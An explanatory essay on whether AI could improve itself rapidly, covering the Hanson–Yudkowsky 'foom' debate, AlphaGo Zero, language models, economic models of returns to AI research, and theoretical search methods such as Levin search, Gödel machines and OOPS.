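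Robin Hanson also argues that large single advances are rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he says that most innovation consists of many small advances and that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly. The most-cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, and he says this pattern is much the same in every academic field, including mathematics. He thinks tools are similar, with most of their total value coming from the many specific ones rather than the few general ones.

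These comparisons are useful only if discoveries about intelligence resemble discoveries about locomotives. A better search engine doesn't improve steelmaking, but a better way of learning might improve both. Hanson recognizes that this is the point in dispute, and told AI Impacts that someone could believe in a "mother lode" of a few big discoveries about intelligence that nobody has reached yet. He sees little reason to believe in one, and suspects that those who do are thinking of fields like mathematics and physics, where a few elegant ideas seem to explain a great deal. He said that his view could change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, or evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains.

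In the 2016 conversation, Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly how to improve in many areas, even if they didn't directly improve its performance in them. The finished system could then be as complicated as Hanson expects without people having to build the complicated parts. This is a good answer to the module argument, because we can't infer from the number of parts in a finished mind how many its designers had to supply.

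### What Hanson denies and what he grants

Much of the debate was about "foom". A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of it as a fast, local increase in one AI's power that takes weeks or hours and leaves that AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson considers this possible but very unlikely. He denies that a project starting with a tiny share of the world's resources could outgrow everyone else combined that quickly, when the others are also trying to innovate and have AI of their own.

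In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he still expects that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every few months or faster. He thinks the change will take about a decade and that AI is the most likely cause. As support, he says that a fully automated factory could already double itself in a few months. An economy that doubles every three months becomes 16 times as large in a year, while one that doubles every 15 years grows by less than 5 per cent.

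A local explosion requires one project to grow much faster than the rest of the world. A project that starts with a ten-thousandth of the world economy has to double about 13 more times than the rest of the world to become larger than everything else combined. If the world doubles every three months and the project every month, this takes around 20 months. To do it in four weeks, the project would have to double about every two days. If its improvements help others as much as they help the project, its share stays the same, however fast everything grows.

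Hanson can accept that k, the return on reinvestment, is above 1 for the world as a whole and still doubt that it would be much higher inside one project than outside. Secrecy might keep a discovery from rivals, but the project would lose the income it could have earned by selling it.

### Engelbart's team

In the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the set again, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought the nearest real example was Engelbart's plan to build tools that help build better tools. Engelbart proposed the plan in 1962 and led a skilled team that worked on it for years.

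In 1968, Engelbart's team gave a demonstration in San Francisco that included the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hong points out in *Reaching For Engelbart's Vision of the Future* that no one had yet come up with the idea of a personal computer. Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over the world, but Hanson argues that it had about as good an opportunity as any group could hope for, because it had a long lead in the most powerful technology of the century and tools that helped to improve each other. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubts that seeing a modern computer would have helped the team much, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

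Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, but for different reasons. One is that most of the work of thinking happens in parts of the brain that a computer like Engelbart's cannot reach. Suppose Engelbart expected better text editing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 per cent, and the hard part of writing would still be finding good arguments and sentences, which would be no easier.

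He also pointed out that a small team gets most of its progress from outside. If a team produces 1 per cent of the advances it uses, a 50 per cent gain in its productivity speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 per cent. Engelbart's group could not improve the chips it bought or the electricity that ran them. In Yudkowsky's view, a project can pull ahead only if it takes over most of the processes that produce its progress, and an AI able to do the intellectual work of the outside world might achieve this.

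Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made office workers only 10 per cent more productive than they had been in the 1950s. He also asked why only changes to a mind should count as recursive. Yudkowsky answered that k mattered, not office productivity. This is a fair reply, since large benefits to office workers need not make anyone much better at designing computers. But computers clearly did help people design better computers, so Hanson was right that the feedback existed, though it was spread over an entire industry.

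What happened to Engelbart's work supports Hanson's view on copying. According to *Designing Interactions*, a history by Bill Moggridge, members of Engelbart's team took their system to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where it became the foundation of the Alto, the first computer with a graphical interface. Apple's Macintosh later used many of the same ideas. The advances spread widely as people changed employers, and the inventors kept little of the advantage. An AI company might not lose its lead in the same way if AI systems did most of its research, because it could run more copies of those systems instead of hiring people who might leave.

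### AlphaGo Zero

The argument resumed in October 2017, when the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. An earlier version had beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, after learning partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games; it started with only the rules and played against itself, at first making random moves.

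For each board position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure used both to explore promising sequences of moves, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winners of the games, which improved the next search, and the cycle repeated. AlphaGo Zero was therefore a self-tuning system with an unusually effective loop. It could adjust millions of numbers in its network, but not the network's design, the search procedure or the score.

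Within 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's specialized chips against its opponent's 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

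Yudkowsky thought DeepMind's Go program was evidence against Hanson. It played better without the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over many centuries. If progress required many components from many sources, he argued, one laboratory should not have been able to pull so far ahead with such a simple system. In about two years, computer Go had gone from having no program close to beating a professional to clearly superhuman play, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky said the gains came faster than he would have predicted, even though he was already expecting fast gains.

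Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which finds trends in data. AlphaGo Zero was another good tool, but people solve most real problems by combining many such tools, and the main difficulty is usually managing the resulting complexity. Hanson thought only broadly capable systems were evidence of how complex such systems have to be, and the human brain was the best example available. In 2019 he accepted that AlphaGo was a larger jump than steady progress would predict, but said it was within the range of jumps seen in the previous 70 years of computing.

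Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning. Both players see the whole board, the rules are exact, and every game has a clear winner. A computer can play millions of games quickly and without consequences. Most economically valuable work has none of these advantages. Few organizations had invested heavily in computer Go before DeepMind became interested, so there was more room for a sudden jump than there would be in a competitive industry.

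DeepMind's tests give Yudkowsky more support on architecture. Replacing the network with a newer type, a residual network, added about 600 Elo points, and combining two separate networks into one added about another 600. A player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97 per cent against the weaker one, so both gains were large. But researchers at Microsoft had invented residual networks and published them in 2015, so one of the most valuable parts of the program came from another company, as Hanson's account would predict.

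AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced two months later, showed that the method was not specific to Go. With almost the same settings, it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and in a later match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to generate the practice games, so those four hours involved a large amount of computing.

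AlphaZero used a general method to learn board games, but it had to train a separate, narrow network for each one. The chess network could not play shogi, and learning one game did not make the next easier to learn. The method's lead in chess also did not last long. Volunteers used the same principles to build Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that won a major computer chess championship in 2019. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a different kind in 2020, and Stockfish won most of the major championships in the following years.

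### One model, many skills

Large language models are the kind of evidence Hanson said would matter, because they are broad. The same model can write programs, translate poetry and prove theorems, although its developers did not build a module for each. In 2017 a commenter under Hanson's reply on AlphaGo Zero suggested that Yudkowsky's view would gain support if AI systems became more capable over a long period without becoming more complicated. Something close to that has happened. Most leading language models since 2018 have used versions of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017 and whose core takes only a few hundred lines of code. The trained models, with their billions of numbers, are extremely complicated, but training produced most of that complexity.

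This is very close to what Open Philanthropy's staff suggested in 2016, and a serious problem for the claim that people would have to improve thousands of modules separately. Hanson conceded part of the point in *Foom Update* (2022). He wrote that the new systems used relatively simple architectures and performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. He also suggested that architecture had a substantial influence, though not obviously a larger one than in most earlier AI.

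Benchmark scores also tend to rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation between language models on a set of standard tests. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) described the results better than one, though three is still far fewer than Hanson's thousands.

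Hanson's arithmetic applies to models as well as to people, so a high correlation could come from many overlapping skills without any single general ability. Studies that compare very small models with very large ones will also find higher correlations than studies that compare only the best models, and most benchmarks consist of questions that a computer can easily mark. The correlations do show that models good at one thing are usually good at others. The main reason is probably that developers can improve many skills at once by training on more data with more computing power. For language models, scale has come fairly close to being the one place to improve intelligence that Hanson had written did not exist.

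AI models' abilities are still uneven. The 80,000 Hours programme on AI timelines contrasts a breakthrough in mathematics with AI's trouble running a business. A person as good at mathematics as a leading model could normally manage a small shop without much difficulty. Hanson's view explains this unevenness better than a strong version of the opposing view, in which improving the general ability should improve everything.

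Hanson has also been right so far that no single project would outrun the rest of the world. In 2022 he noted that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. That was still true of publicly available models in late 2026, although companies also keep stronger ones private. Google's publication of the transformer helped its competitors at least as much as Google itself. Architecture mattered more than Hanson expected, but it did not give its inventors the lasting lead that a local explosion would need.

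His predictions about when AI would arrive have done much worse. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several, which is hard to reconcile with what language models have done since. *Foom Update* also argued that current systems did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", which was reasonable in 2022 but no longer is.

In a 2023 post, Hanson considered whether models like ChatGPT might reach human performance given enough data and computing power. He wrote that even this would not be enough for a sudden explosion, because the model would also have to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures. He had earlier doubted that a project could gain much by specializing in innovation, since he thought it would need to become better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning. But programming and mathematics, both central to AI research,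 are among the things that language models now do best.

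## The case that skill at AI research alone is enough

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about what general ability consists of, but both think a machine needs a lot of it to become much better at innovation. Other writers have dropped this assumption. AI research is one kind of work, and people do nearly all of it on computers. AI systems might take it over while remaining mediocre at treating patients or running a company. If so, the feedback loop could start with a system much narrower than Good's ultraintelligent machine.

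### Research as a collection of tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes AI development as a collection of services, each of which does a limited job for a person or another program. One service might design training algorithms, another search for network architectures, and others write benchmarks or design chips. Drexler points out that none of these jobs "requires universal competence". If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate the tasks of AI research too, and the better AI that results can automate more of them. The collection improves without any single program having to rewrite itself.

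Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services. The pool of services would include one that develops new services, so anyone who needed a new ability could ask for a system that had it. The pool would then be generally intelligent even if none of its members were. This is possible because an AI system, unlike a person, can be competent at a task without being able to learn. Developers use a learning algorithm to train a translation program, for example, but the finished program doesn't need to contain that algorithm or know anything about building AI.

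Several of the services that existed in 2019 were self-tuning systems, such as programs that searched for better settings or architectures. People had to define the search space for each one, and Drexler expected this to require human insight "for some time to come", but he thought narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas. This suggests a way around the stall that ended EURISKO, because a person or another service can give a self-tuning system a new space when it has exhausted the old one. The pace then depends on how quickly people or services can define good new spaces, which is probably one of the hardest research tasks to automate.

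Drexler was less accurate about what kind of system would do the work. He expected specialized tools, and regarded general-purpose agents as a possible product of AI development with no natural role in the process. In practice, AI companies do much of their programming with general language models. The loop requires only that the research tasks get done, so in principle either one model or fifty could do them. But the systems that are now best at AI research are also broad, so it is hard to tell whether a narrower system could have done as well.

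### A gradual start

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that automation will speed up progress gradually. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so someone will probably build it first. An AI slightly worse than an extremely capable one would already transform the world and make the economy grow almost as fast as the more capable one would. Earlier systems would have been speeding up AI research for years by the time AI could do all of it.

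Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines it as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, several times the world economy's normal rate.

Language models fit the gradual picture fairly well, since they went from completing lines of code to writing whole programs over several years. The argument is weaker if a small improvement in ability can make a system much more useful. A research system that needs a person's approval at one step can't go faster than that person, so removing the last such step might matter more than removing all the earlier ones.

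We also can't infer the later pace of growth from a gradual start, because smooth growth can keep accelerating, as in the p = 2 row of the earlier table. After AI takes over research, the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than improvements become harder to find.

### When progress accelerates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare these two effects using a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for software efficiency, roughly how much useful work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let E stand for research effort:

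dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) reflects how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

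Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c · A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. In the notation of the earlier table, p equals 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 in exactly this case. Economists usually express the condition as a ratio, the returns to research:

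r = λ/β > 1

We can estimate this ratio before AI takes over the research, using records of how fast human research effort and efficiency have grown. While people do the research, efficiency grows steadily only if rising effort offsets rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency therefore grows λ/β times as fast as effort, which makes r the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

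Returns to research (r) and Yudkowsky's k both have a threshold at 1, but an r below 1 only makes growth slow down, whereas a k below 1 limits the total improvement.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example on each side of the threshold. Both start with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, but the next doubling takes more papers. In the first example, the number of papers needed triples each time, so each doubling takes longer than the last, while in the second it rises by half, so each doubling takes less time.

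| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if r = 0.63 | Time taken | Papers needed if r = 1.71 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.75 | 0.8 months |

In the second case, the times never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, so diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion. Progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

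Software efficiency can increase greatly even if progress is slowing. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year. If r is 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five days.

### Estimating the returns to research

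The best data come from image recognition. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training image recognition programs doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. It compared this with growth in the number of researchers and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the number of researchers is a rough measure of effort, since researchers' average productivity may have changed. They put r between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stops growing.

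Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from the image-recognition figure and adjusts it five times.

| Consideration | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
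| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before AI takes over all the research | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60 per cent chance that r is above 1. Only the first row is a direct estimate from data on AI research. Evidence supports some of the later steps, but the paper describes the whole exercise as speculative.

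The result depends mostly on the second row, which assumes that using twice the effective computing power to train a more capable model is worth doubling the number of copies twice. The evidence is small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Without this step, r would be about 0.85 even before the last reduction, and progress would slow. An appendix that counts only efficiency gains puts r between 1 and 2, but it leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware.

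An r of 1.2 also implies very little acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that λ is 0.6, β is 0.25, and research labour makes up half of the input to research, with experiments making up the rest. This halves the effect of λ to 0.3, and 0.3 divided by 0.25 is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the pace by only about 3.5 per cent, so efficiency would have to rise a millionfold before the pace doubled. In their simulations r also falls steadily as software approaches its limits. A starting value of 1.2 would drop below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits, measured in doublings.

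In this median case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump at full automation. The paper assumes that replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It also assumes that software has been responsible for half of recent AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up would bring four years of overall progress in one year without further acceleration. The paper gives a 60 per cent chance that software alone will compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20 per cent chance for more than ten years. The 60 per cent estimate depends more on the initial speed-up than on r, and the evidence for that speed-up includes a survey of only five researchers.

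The distance to the limits of software is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated research system will take about 10²⁸ calculations, compared with perhaps 10²⁴ for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that software would have to become 10² to 10⁶ times as efficient to match human learning. They think a further 10⁴- to 10¹⁰-fold improvement may be possible, because people learn from limited and badly organized material and brains have to satisfy biological constraints. Together, these estimates give 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. If the real figure is much smaller, even a high r will produce only a short burst of faster progress.

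Later estimates are similar. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else held progress back, its pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. This projection is more dramatic than the median case above, partly because it doesn't reduce r as software improves.

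In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to these models treating a better researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do eventually limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

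Acceleration therefore requires a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that draw on this uncertainty, self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49 per cent of the time. The model covers only AI's substitution for human thinking, so a shortage of computing power for experiments could lower the odds. But it avoids the most doubtful step in Forethought's calculation and still gives close to even odds, so it is hard to justify much confidence either way.

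### Narrow and broad capabilities

None of these conditions involves medicine, business or politics. Cunningham and colleagues explain why by dividing AI's abilities into narrow capability, which is skill at improving AI algorithms, and broad capability, which is skill at the other work that makes up most of the economy.

They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms raise narrow capability, and narrow capability speeds up the search for still better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities of these two links gives the strength of that loop. Existing algorithms also affect the search directly, usually by making new improvements harder to find. Algorithmic progress accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1:

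direct effect + narrow loop > 1

In the derivation above, the direct effect was 1 − β and the narrow loop was λ, so this is the same condition in a more general form. Broad capability doesn't appear because nothing in the loop uses it, so being bad at an unrelated task, such as selling houses, wouldn't stop an AI from advancing algorithms just as quickly.

Broad capability grows at the rate of algorithmic progress multiplied by its own elasticity to better algorithms. If that elasticity stays constant, broad capability accelerates whenever the algorithms do. If it falls as algorithms improve, the condition gains a negative term:

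direct effect + narrow loop + change in the broad elasticity > 1

Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2. Each tenfold improvement in the algorithms then makes them improve about 1.6 times as fast. If the broad elasticity halves over the same tenfold improvement, the third term is about −0.3 and the total is 0.9. Broad capability then grows at about 0.8 times its previous rate, even as AI research accelerates.

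This could happen because computers can already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems, while there may not be enough data for an AI to learn other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. They think it more likely that progress would speed up across many tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

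They also argue that the elasticity of AI capability to better algorithms has stayed roughly constant so far. But they measure capability with an index built mostly from benchmarks that are easy to score, and that index could keep rising at the same rate even if AI fell behind at managing people or running a business.

In the model, skill at AI research could be enough to accelerate AI research, a weaker claim than Good's. Cunningham and colleagues do not think the loop can sustain itself yet, and they expect growth spurts in which AI improves only some of the algorithms. A narrow acceleration could still greatly affect fields such as computer security, where the work is mostly code.

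### Whether broad ability needs practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that broad ability will not quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Reed pictures an AI that improves itself inside a data centre, cut off from the rest of the economy. Its test scores would rise, but it would not learn to cure diseases or manage a large company.

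The argument starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains enormous amounts of code, so a model that learns to predict the text also learns to do the work. For most jobs, the text only describes the work, and learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples of the right kind. Reed compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games, and says that predicting every word of a president's biography would not teach a model to become president.

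Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap either, because an AI that has never had access to a real task can't tell whether its simulation of that task is accurate. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known set of software problems. Reed also uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that some information exists only after people act. For example, a computer can't look up what customers will pay for a new product, because they haven't decided yet.

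None of this requires r to be below 1. In the 2026 model's terms, Reed gives a reason for the broad elasticity to fall, but the narrow loop could continue as before. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish AI software, where AI agents can quickly test changes, from fields like biology, where progress may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

The most promising way around the problem is for AI researchers to improve learning itself. If they could build a model that learned a new job at least as quickly as a talented person, they would not have to teach it every job in advance. Reed doubts that anyone could choose between learning algorithms without a wide range of real problems to test them on, but researchers could test how quickly a model learns without having an example of every job. They could remove a branch of chemistry from its training data, or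 give it an unfamiliar game, and measure how much practice it needed. Such tests would show whether one learning algorithm was better than another across many fields, though they would not prove that the model could learn to run a company.

Practice might also take AI much less time than it takes people. Drexler points out that many copies of a system can work at once, pool their experience and pass on what they learn as a software update. A thousand copies that each spent a month in a job would gain more than 80 years of experience. Developers of self-driving cars already combine data from large fleets this way.

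Having many copies of an AI practice at once cannot shorten every delay. A thousand copies studying a five-year clinical trial would still have to wait for patients' results, and a thousand new businesses would all have to wait for customers. A better learner could learn more from each result and choose its experiments more carefully. But it would probably still master programming and mathematics well before medicine or management, and the length of the gap would depend largely on how long the slowest essential feedback takes to arrive.

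## What the most general search methods cost

A general learner matters to the speed of self-improvement because it could work on problems that nobody had prepared it for. Computer scientists have had such a method since 1973. It needs no training and can solve any problem that some program can solve, as long as the answer can be checked quickly. But it is far too slow for serious work, for a reason that limits how much speed generality can provide on its own.

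### Levin's universal search

Suppose the task is to find the factors of a large number. Multiplying the proposed factors together quickly checks an answer. A computer could run every possible program, shortest first, until one printed the right factors, but some programs never stop, and the search would get stuck on the first of these. The mathematician Leonid Levin avoided this by running all the programs at once and giving longer ones less time. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes the method as a loop:

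1. Set a time budget, T, of one step.
2. Let each program of ℓ bits run for 2^−ℓ × T steps, so that its share halves with every extra bit of length, and check anything it prints.
3. If no program has printed a correct answer, double T and repeat step 2.

The programs must be written in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the shares never add up to more than the budget.

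Suppose a program of ℓ bits would solve the problem in t steps, including the check. It finishes in the first round in which its share of the round's budget, T, is at least t, so T must be at least 2^ℓ × t. Because T doubles each round, that round's budget is less than twice this amount, and the earlier rounds together use less than that round does. The total is therefore below 4 × 2^ℓ × t. The factor of 4 comes from restarting the programs, and most accounts ignore it. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025), for example, gives the slowdown as 2^ℓ.

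For a 20-bit solution, 2^ℓ is about a million, so if the program takes one second to run, the search takes about 12 days. For a 100-bit solution, which is about 12 characters of ordinary text, the factor is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even if that program ran in a millionth of a second, the search would take 40 quadrillion years, almost three million times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times as fast could find solutions only about ten bits longer in the same time.

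In theory this is still an excellent result, because the slowdown depends on the length of the solution and not on the size of the problem. On large enough problems, Levin's search is slower than the best possible program by at most a fixed factor. But that factor can be enormous, and Schmidhuber quotes Levin as saying, "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." Marcus Hutter, who worked with Schmidhuber, later found a method that cuts the factor to below 5 by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast, but the proof search adds a fixed delay at the start that may be just as large.

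Levin's search has two further weaknesses as a way for an AI to improve itself. It never changes its own procedure, so it is as slow on its thousandth problem as on its first. It also needs a quick way to check each candidate solution, and there may be no quick way to tell whether a rewritten AI is better. If the goal is success over the AI's whole lifetime, fully testing one candidate means running it for that long.

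### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed replacing these long tests with proofs. He named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine starts with one part that does ordinary work, such as controlling a robot, and another that searches for proofs about the whole program. Its designers supply axioms describing the hardware, the program's own code, its surroundings as far as they know them, and the formula for measuring success.

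The proof searcher produces possible rewrites and tries to prove that making each one now will lead to more success than leaving the program as it is. The machine rewrites itself only when it has a valid proof. An unchanged program could still find a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that this rewrite is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck at a local optimum, as a hill-climbing program can. The machine can also rewrite the proof searcher, so one success can make the next one come sooner.

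Finding a proof takes much more computation than checking one, which only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If there are ten possible moves at every line, there are 10²⁰ possible proofs of 20 lines. Schmidhuber's proof searcher uses Levin's method to search through programs that print proofs, which helps if a short program can print a long proof. But it still has Levin's slowdown, and the machine has to get through this slow search before it can make its first improvement.

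Some rewrites would be fairly easy to justify. If a new version of a subroutine gives the same output in half the time, the machine doesn't need to calculate exactly how much it will gain. But compilers already make this kind of improvement. Whether a new way of training a neural network works depends on data and tasks that no set of axioms fully describes, and researchers normally test it by training a network.

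Gödel also proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine might have to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about an improvement if no proof of its value exists. That seems wrong, since engineers constantly adopt changes because they worked in tests.

Another objection, that computers were bad at proving theorems, was reasonable in 2003 but is much weaker now that AI systems have proved famous conjectures. But those systems learned from a large amount of existing mathematics and had precise statements to prove. Proving that a rewrite will help in the real world would first require an accurate mathematical description of the relevant part of the world. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system with a similar name, tests its changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they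 help.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, reduces search time in a different way. It solves tasks in sequence and permanently stores each successful program. On a new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh programs. Both kinds can run stored programs, edit copies of them, and change how likely the search is to try each instruction next.

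If a solution takes 100 bits to write from scratch but only 25 when it can call a stored program, the slowdown falls from about 10³⁰ to 34 million. If the stored programs are useless, OOPS loses little by having them. Schmidhuber calculates that it takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal search with the same starting probabilities. Splitting the time in half, repeatedly doubling the budget and resetting the computer's memory can each make the search take up to twice as long.

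He tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 30 disks has more than a billion moves, but a very short program that calls itself can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. OOPS started with about 70 basic instructions, and in a week it could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks.

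Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, writing a given number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. In about a third of a day it found a program that called itself and worked for any number. Two or three days later it had a general solution to the Hanoi puzzle, which it used on every version up to 30 disks.

The Hanoi program had ten instructions. The first three made the search more likely to try instructions from the earlier solution, and the other seven solved the puzzle. Choosing those seven at random would succeed about once in 11 trillion attempts, while the search had about a one in 11 billion chance of choosing the full program. Using the earlier solution therefore made the search about a thousand times as fast, saving several years.

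Schmidhuber had also helped OOPS by choosing the easier task and by making some useful instructions more likely from the start. He notes that if he had used hindsight to remove every instruction except the seven the solution needed, OOPS would have had about a one in 800,000 chance of guessing the solution. It could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour without any earlier training, so knowing which instructions mattered would have helped far more than everything OOPS learned for itself.

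OOPS does not invent its own series of easier tasks, and a badly chosen series can take longer to solve than the final task would alone. Each new solution also has to be fairly close to the programs already stored. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limits of physics, might find 200 additional bits of program code in a minute. By the same figures, finding 300 bits would take about 3 × 10²¹ years.

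### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem in 1997 that seems to rule out general problem solvers altogether. Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives every candidate a score. Now take any two search methods, a and b, that never test the same candidate twice, and let d be any list of scores that they might see in their first m trials. Then

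Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Here P is the probability that the method obtains exactly those scores, and each sum runs over every possible f. If all problems are weighted equally, any measure of success based on the scores has the same average for both methods.

Suppose each of three designs either works or fails, which gives eight possible problems. Whichever two designs a method tests, at least one works in six of the eight. Finding that the first design works doesn't help in choosing the second, because each remaining design still works in exactly half of the problems that are left. A method that always moves towards worse scores does as well on average as one that moves towards better ones.

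The theorem shows that no method is best when averaged over all possible problems, but one method can still be better than another on the problems people actually have. Nearly all possible problems are patternless, like a table filled in by rolling dice, whereas in real problems, similar designs usually give related results. Schmidhuber adds that an infinite set of problems can't be weighted equally, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

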